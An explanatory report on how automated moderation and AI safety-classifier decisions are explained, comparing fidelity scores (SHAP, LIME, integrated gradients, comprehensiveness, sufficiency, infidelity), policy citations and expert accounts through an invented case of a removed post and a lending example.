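# Explanations of automated decisions: what fidelity scores, policy citations and expert accounts can show

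## What it means to explain an automated decision

Social media platforms and AI chatbot companies use software to make many decisions about what people may post or ask. On platforms, this is called content moderation. The operator compares what users publish with its written rules, and removes, hides or leaves up each item. Chatbot operators use safety classifiers, which are models that screen what goes into an AI system and what comes out. When such a system removes a post or blocks a request, the person affected may ask why, and so may the operator's staff, a regulator or a court.

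An automated decision can be explained in three ways. The first is a computed explanation of which words influenced the model, with a fidelity score meant to measure how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour. The second is a policy citation, which names a rule as the reason for the decision. The third is an explanation in words from a human expert, such as an experienced moderator. These accounts mostly answer different questions, so they generally can't be ranked as better or worse answers to the same one.

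### From content to action

Most moderation decisions involve no person. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, as it stood in October 2023, the company removes millions of violating posts and accounts daily, most of them automatically and often before anyone has seen them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* sets out a further shift towards AI systems, alongside human judgment.

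An automated decision about a post involves several components. A written policy states what the platform forbids. A model processes the post and returns a score, often a probability that the post breaks the policy. Other software then compares the score with a threshold and acts. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and separate enforcement software deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team, whose members can make the final decision.

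A full explanation of why a post came down must include the threshold, even though it is not part of the model. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would "tune our content filters to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). After a change like that, a post that would have come down a week earlier can stay up, even with the same words and the same score.

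Chatbot screening works similarly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-step process for sensitive domains such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first flag content that might matter, and they are designed to miss little even if that means many false alarms. A slower model then checks the flagged content against a detailed policy, and its verdict helps determine how the system responds.

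A traditional classifier learns a boundary between safe and unsafe content from thousands of examples that people have labelled. It "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI puts it, so if a platform cites a rule for the classifier's decision, the citation must come from a category label or a later lookup. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for others to run and adapt, instead take the policy and the content together and return a verdict with reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows developers how to also ask for rule numbers, a confidence level and a short rationale.

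That makes a citation more interesting, but it does not show that the cited rule produced the verdict. The guide advises developers to have the model "decide, then justify briefly". This order leaves room for post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and attaching a fitting reason afterwards. The models also write out reasoning before the verdict, and OpenAI presents this reasoning as a way for developers to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Experiments are needed to test whether the reasoning does show this. Reading the policy does not guarantee better decisions either. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models.

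### The Norland post

In an invented case, a user writes, "The mayor said people from Norland are rats. He should resign." Rule 2 of the platform's policy prohibits comparing people to animals because of their nationality. Rule 5 allows users to quote such speech to report or condemn it. The platform gives a model the rules and the post. The model returns a violation probability of 0.92 and cites rule 2, and the system removes the post.

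When the author asks why, she may want to know what in her post affected the model's decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a study by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, distinguishes three questions of this kind. Someone may want to know the main factors in a decision, whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases came out differently. Here, the author could ask whether "rats" counted for more than "Norland", whether the post would have stayed up without its second sentence, or why a newspaper's report of the same remark is still up. These questions are all about causes, so an engineer could investigate them by experimenting on the system, without forming a view about what the policy ought to allow.

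She may instead be asking which rule covers her post. The engineer's experiments don't show this, so somebody has to read the rules. Rule 2 covers the comparison with rats, and rule 5 covers quoting it.

Her question may instead be a complaint, in which case she wants to know whether the decision was right. On a plain reading it was wrong, because she reports the mayor's words and calls for his resignation, which is condemnation, and rule 5 allows that. The removal would still be a mistake even if the platform told her exactly which words raised the score and correctly said that rule 2 forbids such comparisons.

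### Faithfulness, plausibility and justification

Researchers distinguish between faithfulness, plausibility and justification. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the reasons people give. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many papers on language models for conflating the two, and urged researchers to state which one they were measuring. A justification is a reason why a decision is right under some rule, whether or not that reason produced the decision.

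Each can hold without the others. For example, suppose the operator of a health chatbot permits advice only about human patients. A user asks how many aspirin she can give her dog, and the guardrail model (the model that classifies requests and replies as allowed or not) blocks the question. Suppose also that the model blocks every request containing the word "aspirin".

- "The request contains the word aspirin" is faithful. Hardly anyone would accept it as a good ground, and no rule forbids the word.
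- "The answer might poison the dog" is what most people would offer if asked. It played no part in the decision, and the operator has no rule about the safety of animals.
- "The service covers human patients only" justifies the block. It played no part either, and few users would guess it.

The worst explanations convince people but misreport the cause of a decision, since they give people no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the inaccurate explanation attached to it. A faithful explanation that fails to convince people can still be valuable. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong prediction may have a faithful explanation. If the model in the Norland case gave no weight to the words "The mayor said", a faithful explanation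 would expose the error.

Nobody can tell by inspection how faithful an explanation is to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation may be unfaithful even if it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights would show what the model had relied on.

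Experiments support part of this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on several methods of training models to use the intended evidence rather than a shortcut. Two of the methods raised the explanations' plausibility more consistently than their fidelity. Another made models more robust when the shortcut changed, but lowered fidelity. These were controlled tests with planted shortcuts, and conditions in a working moderation system are different, but the results are evidence against inferring an explanation's fidelity from its plausibility or from the model's robustness.

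Many explanations can fit the same decision. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare them to the infinitely many curves that pass through a single point, though only one explanation matches the process the system followed. Researchers cannot look that process up, so they rely on proxies, most commonly deleting words and observing the output. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". Jacovi and Goldberg would stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation loses something by simplifying the process it describes, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

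Plausibility is no more reliable as a standard in this field. Annotators of hate speech interpret the same post differently and give different reasons, depending on their backgrounds and values. So, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, comparing an explanation with one person's treats other valid readings as errors.

### Would a justification be enough?

Some philosophers think that people in the author's position should stop asking for causes. Their argument starts from an established distinction between normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate the distinction with John, who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the service will test for it. His motive explains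 the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting any recipient at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that the usual methods for explaining opaque models are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. They think people need a justification, and that a model that is reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. They draw an analogy with an appeal court, where the judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave in her opinion and does not try to find out what really moved her.

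The comparison works fairly well for appeals against moderation decisions, because a reviewer who has the Norland post and the rules can see that rule 5 applies without access to the model. It is much less suited to complaints about hidden influences. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that society often prescribes what a decision must not take into account, such as race in a criminal prosecution. A sound justification cannot show that the forbidden factor played no part. Suppose that the platform's model scored posts about mayors more harshly than the same posts about anyone else. Each removal might still fit a rule, and the bias would show only if someone compared decisions or tested the model. Babic and colleagues concede a similar point in a footnote, where they accept that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter on appeal.

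Legal writers also use the word "justification" more broadly. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, treats an explanation as the part of a justification that identifies the factors that led to a decision. A full justification also shows why the decision is right and just. By that standard, a notice that only names rule 2 is incomplete. The narrower sense is more useful for moderation because it lets people ask whether a rule fits a removal before they know what caused the removal.

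### What evidence each claim needs

For the Norland post, a computed explanation might highlight "people from Norland are rats" and give a score for how far the probability of 0.92 falls without those words. The policy citation is to rule 2, on comparing people to animals because of nationality. An experienced moderator would probably write that the author quotes the comparison to condemn it, so rule 5 protects the post. All three accounts could be true, but how much they show about why the post was removed depends on the evidence behind them.

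Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sorts such evidence by the claim it can support. Wang writes about language models that explain human decisions, such as why a person preferred one gamble to another. This report applies the distinction to decisions that models make, so the moderation model takes the place of the person.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
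|---|---|---|
| Predicting the decision | Accurate forecasts of choices in new cases | Why the choices went that way |
| Producing a rationale | Readers or experts judge the account plausible, informative or in line with theory | Whether the account tracks the source of the decision |
| Explaining the decision | Tests that tie the account to a stated target and rule out weaker rivals | Anything beyond the target, task and population tested |

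A system that forecasts choices well, combined with one that writes persuasive reasons for them, would earn the first two kinds of credit but might still get nothing right about the causes. For the third kind, Wang asks researchers to say what the account is supposed to be right about, show that a system that only writes plausible stories could not have passed the same test, choose a test that suits the target, and claim no more than the test covered. In the gambling example, a model may attribute a choice to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Any system that has a record of the choice and a textbook definition of loss aversion could produce that explanation. A better test would change which outcomes count as losses and check whether the choices shift as the account implies.

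By this standard, the citation of rule 2 for the Norland post counts only as a rationale, because a person or a second language model that saw only the post, the rules and the verdict could have supplied the same citation. To go further, one would first have to choose a target, such as the claim that the model ignored the quotation. One could test that claim with a counterfactual test, which changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. Here it would compare the post with a version that lacks the words "The mayor said". If both versions scored about 0.92, that would be evidence that the attribution to the mayor carried little weight in this post. Whether the text of rule 2 had any influence would need a separate test.

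People, including experts, have limited access to what shaped their own judgments, and Wang treats their reports as data whose value depends on how they were produced. The moderator's note on the Norland post may be an excellent reading of rule 5 but a poor guide to what the model did, or even to what the moderator first noticed.

One pragmatic objection is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts that such rationales are useful, but not that this makes them explanations, which seems right for moderation too. The citation of rule 2 is useful to the author even if the rule had no influence on the model, because she learns from it what she has to answer, and she can respond by citing rule 5.

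## How fidelity scores are computed

An engineer first produces an explanation of the Norland removal by running a method that assigns an importance value to every word in the post. These values are called an attribution, and she usually takes the words with the highest values as the rationale. To compute the fidelity score, she edits the post, runs the model again and compares the change in its output with what the explanation implies.

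In the formulas below, x is the post and s(x) is the model's score for its original decision, that the post breaks the policy. Here, s(x) = 0.92. Edited versions are scored for the same decision, so a score of 0.21 would mean a 21% probability that the edited post breaks the policy, and the model would lean towards leaving it up.

### From the model to an attribution

The simplest method leaves out one word at a time. The engineer deletes "rats" and the score falls to 0.21, so "rats" gets a value of 0.92 − 0.21 = 0.71. If deleting "Norland" brings the score to 0.80, "Norland" gets 0.12. The post has eleven words, so she needs eleven extra runs of the model.

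Deleting one word at a time works badly when either of two words is enough for a high score. Suppose the mayor had called people "rats and vermin". Deleting only "rats" might lower the score from 0.92 to 0.90, and so might deleting only "vermin", while deleting both lowers it to 0.20. Each insult would get 0.02, and a reader would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this by measuring what a word adds in different combinations. "Rats" adds 0.02 when "vermin" is present and 0.70 when it is absent, for an average of 0.36. "Vermin" gets 0.36 too, and together they account for the whole fall of 0.72. In a post of M words, the value of word i is

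value of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other words and |S| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on Shapley values. They proved that, among explanations that add up one value per feature, only those using Shapley values meet three conditions. The values must sum to the difference between the model's output and a base value. An absent feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, its value must not fall.

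Calculating exact SHAP values takes a lot of computation. An eleven-word post has 2,048 possible subsets of words, and a fifty-word post has about a million billion, so in practice SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of these subsets. Most models also can't process a post with gaps in it, so SHAP defines the score of a partial post as the model's expected output given the words that remain. Common approximations of that expectation assume that features occur independently of one another, which is not true of words in a sentence.

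LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The engineer generates many versions of the post with random words missing and records the model's score for each. She then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original, and caps the number of words the formula may use. With a cap of two, the fit for the Norland post might be

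score ≈ 0.10 + 0.60 (if "rats" is present) + 0.20 (if "Norland" is present)

The attribution is then 0.60 for "rats", 0.20 for "Norland" and zero for everything else. The value for "rats" differs from the earlier 0.71 because the formula is fitted to many versions of the post at once, including some with most of the other words removed.

Ribeiro and colleagues used such a list to examine a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup messages with 94% accuracy. Someone who looked only at that figure would have trusted the classifier, but the list showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheist class.

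LIME chooses its versions of a post at random, so two runs on the same post can give different values. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. The values also depend on how the versions are weighted. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and changes the weights. Under their weights, a version of an eleven-word post with one word removed counts 126 times as much as a version with five removed.

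While these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, gradient methods need its internals. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score changes when those numbers change very slightly. This can mislead if the score has levelled off, because a small change to a decisive word may then have almost no effect. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline to the real input. It multiplies each number's average gradient by how far that number moved from the baseline, and the resulting values sum to s(x) minus the baseline's score.

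The "blank" input used as a baseline can be defined in several ways. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested four baselines on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals: zeros, the model's mask symbol, its padding symbol and the average of all its word vectors. The mask symbol gave the worst fidelity scores on all four of their datasets, though the differences were small. Integrated gradients took about 0.45 seconds per short text, compared with 0.05 for two methods that scored worse.

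### From an attribution to a rationale

Two of the most common fidelity scores apply to a rationale, so the engineer has to turn her list of values into a set of words. She usually takes the k words with the highest values. For the Norland post, k = 1 gives "rats" and k = 2 gives "rats" and "Norland". The rationale doesn't include the values, so an attribution that gives "rats" 0.60 and one that gives it 0.71 produce the same rationale and therefore the same score.

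The usual way of scoring rationales comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven existing text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and reading reports of medical trials, but not content moderation. For each dataset, *ERASER* sets k to the average length of the human rationales, so the people who marked the passages helped determine the fidelity scores, even though these scores are about the model.

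### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues adapted two measures from earlier research. If R is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If "rats" is the rationale for the Norland post, deleting it lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.21, so comprehensiveness is 0.71. When the engineer deletes everything except "rats", the model returns 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.04. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the score should fall without the words the model relied on. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the score. The name "sufficiency" misleads many readers, since a low value means that the rationale is sufficient. Either number is negative if the score rises after the edit.

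Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims. In the "rats and vermin" version, a rationale of "rats" might still have a sufficiency of 0.04, but its comprehensiveness would be only 0.02, because "vermin" keeps the score up when "rats" is removed. The rationale would be enough to produce the decision but would leave out half of the evidence for it.

The sufficiency of 0.04 is more interesting to the person who wrote the post, because it means the model scored the bare word "rats" almost as high as her whole post. That fits the suspicion that the model ignored the quotation. The counterfactual test on "The mayor said" is still needed, because the words around "rats" might have raised and lowered the score by equal amounts.

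A long rationale can do well on both measures without explaining anything. If a blank post scores 0.02, a rationale of all eleven words has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90, so it does better than "rats" on both. Scores are comparable only between rationales of similar length, so the choice of k matters.

No fixed score counts as high, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random orderings of the words for comparison. LIME had the best comprehensiveness of the methods they tried on both film reviews (0.187, against 0.058 for random orderings) and a task about whether one sentence follows from another (0.437, against 0.081). A comprehensiveness of 0.19 would therefore be good on the reviews but mediocre on the sentence pairs. The reviews averaged 774 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the sentence pairs 16, and a long review probably contains more spare evidence that the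 model can use when some words are removed. For sufficiency, where lower is better, rationales from the model's attention weights, which govern how it combines information from different words, scored 0.583 on the sentence pairs, worse than the 0.487 for random orderings.

### Infidelity and surrogate fit

Infidelity uses the values that a rationale throws away. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions about how the output will change, and measure how far off the predictions are:

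infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

The evaluator chooses which edits to average over. For each edit, the predicted change is the size of the edit to each feature times that feature's value, added up over the features. When an edit deletes whole words, the prediction is the sum of the deleted words' values. The following results are for three deletions, using the LIME values above and assuming that the post scores 0.05 with both words deleted.

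| Deleted | Predicted fall | Observed fall | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rats" | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.0121 |
| "Norland" | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.0064 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.0049 |

Infidelity over these three edits is 0.0078, and lower is better. The attribution gives too little weight to "rats" and too much to "Norland". Comprehensiveness could not have revealed these errors, because it would be the same for any attribution that ranks "rats" first.

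The choice of edits largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the evaluator tests only single deletions, no attribution can have lower infidelity than the one obtained by leaving out one word at a time. In the Norland case, that method gave "rats" the value 0.71 by measuring the same fall that the test then checks. The gradient is the best possible attribution for vanishingly small changes, and Shapley values are the best for a particular random mix of deletions. A report that one method has lower infidelity than another is therefore of little use unless it also describes the edits.

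A related measure uses only correlation. The evaluator deletes many different sets of words and checks whether sets with a larger total attribution value produce larger falls in the model's output. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) calls this sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features in each set. Halving every attribution value would leave the correlation unchanged but alter the infidelity.

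The same paper notes that researchers mainly use the word "fidelity" for something else, namely how well a simple stand-in model, or surrogate, agrees with the original. LIME's linear formula is a surrogate. If g is the surrogate and z is an edited version of the post, LIME's measure of misfit is

misfit = sum over all z of (closeness of z to x) × (s(z) − g(z))²

For the version without "rats", the surrogate gives 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and the model gives 0.21, so the squared gap is 0.0081. The table shows 0.0121 because infidelity compares changes in the score, while surrogate fit compares the scores themselves. The surrogate gives the full post 0.90 and the model gives it 0.92, so the surrogate starts 0.02 too low and ends 0.09 too high. It therefore underestimates the fall in the score by 0.11, which is 0.0121 when squared.

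Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit along with the explanation. This seems sensible, because sometimes no linear formula fits. For example, the word "rats" might affect a model's output only when a nationality appears in the same sentence. Any fixed value for "rats" will then be wrong for some versions of the post.

### The evaluator's choices

Deleting a word can leave text such as "The mayor said people from Norland are. He should resign.", which is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, argue that a model probably doesn't process such fragments as it does whole sentences. They instead blank out a random part of the list of numbers that represents each word. To test comprehensiveness, they blank out a larger part for words with higher importance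 values, and to test sufficiency, they keep a larger part for those words. This also brings the importance values back into the score, since every word counts in proportion to its importance.

To test the change, they counted how often each measure gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. The soft version of comprehensiveness did so in about 53% of comparisons, up from 39% for ordinary comprehensiveness but only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

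Evaluators can't simply delete a feature from tabular data, so they have to substitute a value. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) tested explanations of models that predict diabetes and heart disease, and replaced each removed feature with its average in the data. They warn that this may bias their estimates.

Many researchers average over several values of k to avoid depending on a single one. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. In an eleven-word post, 1% and 5% are each less than one word, so the result depends on how the software rounds. Conti and colleagues instead remove one more feature at each step until none are left. Plotting the score after every step gives a deletion curve, which should drop steeply at the start if the explanation ranks the right features first. Comprehensiveness is then the average distance between the curve and the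 original score. For the Norland post, the score falls by 0.71 at k = 1 and 0.87 at k = 2, an average of 0.79. The formulas in both papers also include k = 0, where nothing is removed and the fall is zero, which lowers the average to 0.53.

The evaluator also chooses which output to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows s to be either a probability or a logit, the logarithm of the odds, which magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. In logits, the comprehensiveness of "rats" is 3.77 and its sufficiency is 0.45. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), the measure is only whether the predicted label changes.

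For moderation, the label has an advantage over the score because users care whether their post stays up. Suppose the platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more. The full post scores 0.92 and is removed, while "rats" alone scores 0.88 and would stay up. The sufficiency of 0.04 looks almost perfect, even though the rationale alone would not get the post removed.

Normalization corrects for differences in how models score a blank input. If one model gives a blank post 0.02 and another gives it 0.60, the second model's score has much less room to fall. Zhao and Aletras use a correction from earlier work that divides by the fall from the full text to a blank input. In the Norland case that fall is 0.90, so normalized comprehensiveness is 0.71 / 0.90 = 0.79. The correction also reverses the sufficiency scale, so that a rationale that fully reproduces the score gets 1 and a blank one gets 0.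 "Rats" gets (0.90 − 0.04) / 0.90 = 0.96. Whether a sufficiency close to 1 is very good or very bad therefore depends on whether the paper uses this correction.

| Work | What it records | How much it removes or keeps | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Fall in the probability of the original class | Average human length, or an average over five percentages | Lower |
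| Zhao and Aletras | The same fall, relative to a blank input | Average over the same five percentages | Higher |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the label changes | Average over many values of k | Higher |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | Size of the change in output, in either direction | A separate result for each percentage of words | Lower |
| Conti and colleagues | Fall in the probability of the original class | Average over every number of features | Lower |

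### Scores for hate speech classifiers

Research on hate speech still relies on these measures. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports comprehensiveness as "prediction drop", the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both ERASER measures, along with soft versions like those of Zhao and Aletras. Its rationales come from the attention weights of classifiers trained on both human highlights and labels.

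One of their classifiers first learned to predict which words people had highlighted and then learned to classify posts. On HateXplain, a set of 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, its comprehensiveness was 0.479 and its sufficiency 0.067. With soft masking, the scores were 0.652 and 0.145, so comprehensiveness improved and sufficiency got worse. Another classifier, which learned to match its attention to the highlights directly, had a sufficiency of −0.013 without soft masking, which means that on average it was slightly more confident when it saw only the rationale than the whole post.

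Muscato and colleagues repeated the work on 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. The method that had scored 0.479 for comprehensiveness in English scored 0.158 in Portuguese, even though the classifier was right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% in English. The Portuguese classifier started from a different language model and chose between two labels instead of three. Either difference could change how far its confidence falls when words are removed, so the lower score doesn't mean that the Portuguese explanations were a third as faithful.

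## Why fidelity scores disagree and what a high score proves

Suppose a second engineer explains the removal of the Norland post by highlighting two words, "rats" and "mayor". Deleting both lowers the model's score from 0.92 to 0.12, and keeping only those two words gives a score of 0.80. Her rationale does better than "rats" alone on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

| Rationale | Score without it | Score of it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
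|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rats" | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| "rats", "mayor" | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Neither engineer has made a mistake. The word "mayor" raises the score from 0.12 to 0.21 when "rats" is removed from the post, but lowers it from 0.88 to 0.80 when added to "rats" alone. Comprehensiveness reflects the first effect and sufficiency reflects the second, so they rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

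Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they put at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. The second engineer's rationale is a word longer, which usually raises the comprehensiveness score, but a reversal can also occur between rationales of the same length. Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses an invented model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input. Each explanation's rationale is its two highest-ranked features.

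| Explanation | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is best on one measure. Infidelity here tests only single deletions, and the first explanation gives the exact fall in score for each of them (12, 3, 2 and 1), so its infidelity is zero. But deleting features 3 and 4 together, which leaves only features 1 and 2, lowers the score from 20 to 1. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when deleted one at a time because either can stand in for the other, as "rats" and "vermin" could in the earlier example.

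One invented case is enough to satisfy the definition, so the proof does not show how often measures reverse each other on real models.

### The choices behind a score

Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements between fidelity scores to three choices the evaluator makes: which edited inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine those responses into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in terms of these choices and checked that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

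The second choice, whether to count only falls in the score or changes in both directions, matters a lot for moderation. Comprehensiveness treats only a fall as evidence that the highlighted words mattered. Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top-ranked features and counts any change, up or down. Suppose an explanation highlights "The mayor said", and deleting those words raises the violation score because they had counted in the author's favour. Comprehensiveness would be negative, which suggests a bad explanation. A measure that counted changes in both directions would treat the rise as evidence that the words mattered.

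Researchers might disagree about such choices because they have different concepts of faithfulness. For example, one researcher might require the model's internal computation to run through the highlighted words, while another is satisfied if deleting them lowers the score. Or they might agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors, in which case better instruments would end the dispute. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a third possibility, that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but this doesn't settle what the explanation asserts.

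A highlighted word has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the highlight claims. An engineer who highlights "rats" might mean that the prediction depends on that word, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the word alone is enough to produce the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Neither is the real meaning of highlighting, so on this view the useful question is which claim people need to rely on in a given setting.

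I find this convincing for the measures they cover.

Shanklin and colleagues have a weaker case against rival concepts of faithfulness. Their framework admits only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so the measures were bound to share a behavioural standard of accuracy. The case therefore does not refute the view that faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the family of measures they studied.

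### A worked case: reasons for refusing credit

Their example of a setting that settles some of these choices is lending. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a merely plausible reason is not enough. The lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the duty applied in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in effect.

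Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related inputs into factors an applicant could understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile the bank would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

Someone has to choose the reference profile. Suppose an applicant has eight years of credit history, borderline approved applicants have six and the strongest have twenty. Her history looks like a reason for the refusal if she is compared with the strongest applicants, but not if she is compared with the borderline ones. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, because the notice is meant to explain why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and partly to show her where she fell short.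 One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the approval line but doesn't require it. The Wells Fargo procedure also permits one, although the researchers' own illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

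The setting does not determine how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

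Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, the penalty remains after correcting only one, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, along with what response should count in a notice's favour and how to combine the responses.

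The choice of reference also matters in moderation. Comprehensiveness compares the Norland post with a fragment of it, but the person who wrote the post probably wants to know how it differs from a version that would have stayed up. With the removal threshold of 0.90 from the earlier example, deleting only "Norland" lowers the score to 0.80, so the post would have stayed up. When the engineer deletes one word at a time, "Norland" has about a sixth of the importance of "rats", but deleting either word would have changed the outcome.

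### Inputs unlike the training data

Even after an evaluator has chosen a claim to test, deleting words still leaves broken sentences unlike the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. If the score falls on such an input, the cause might be the loss of important words or the model's erratic response to the broken sentence.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a neutral colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, and the original model had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

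"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. On three image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by three standard methods, including integrated gradients, reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Removing those chosen by two methods that combine many noisy estimates reduced it far more.

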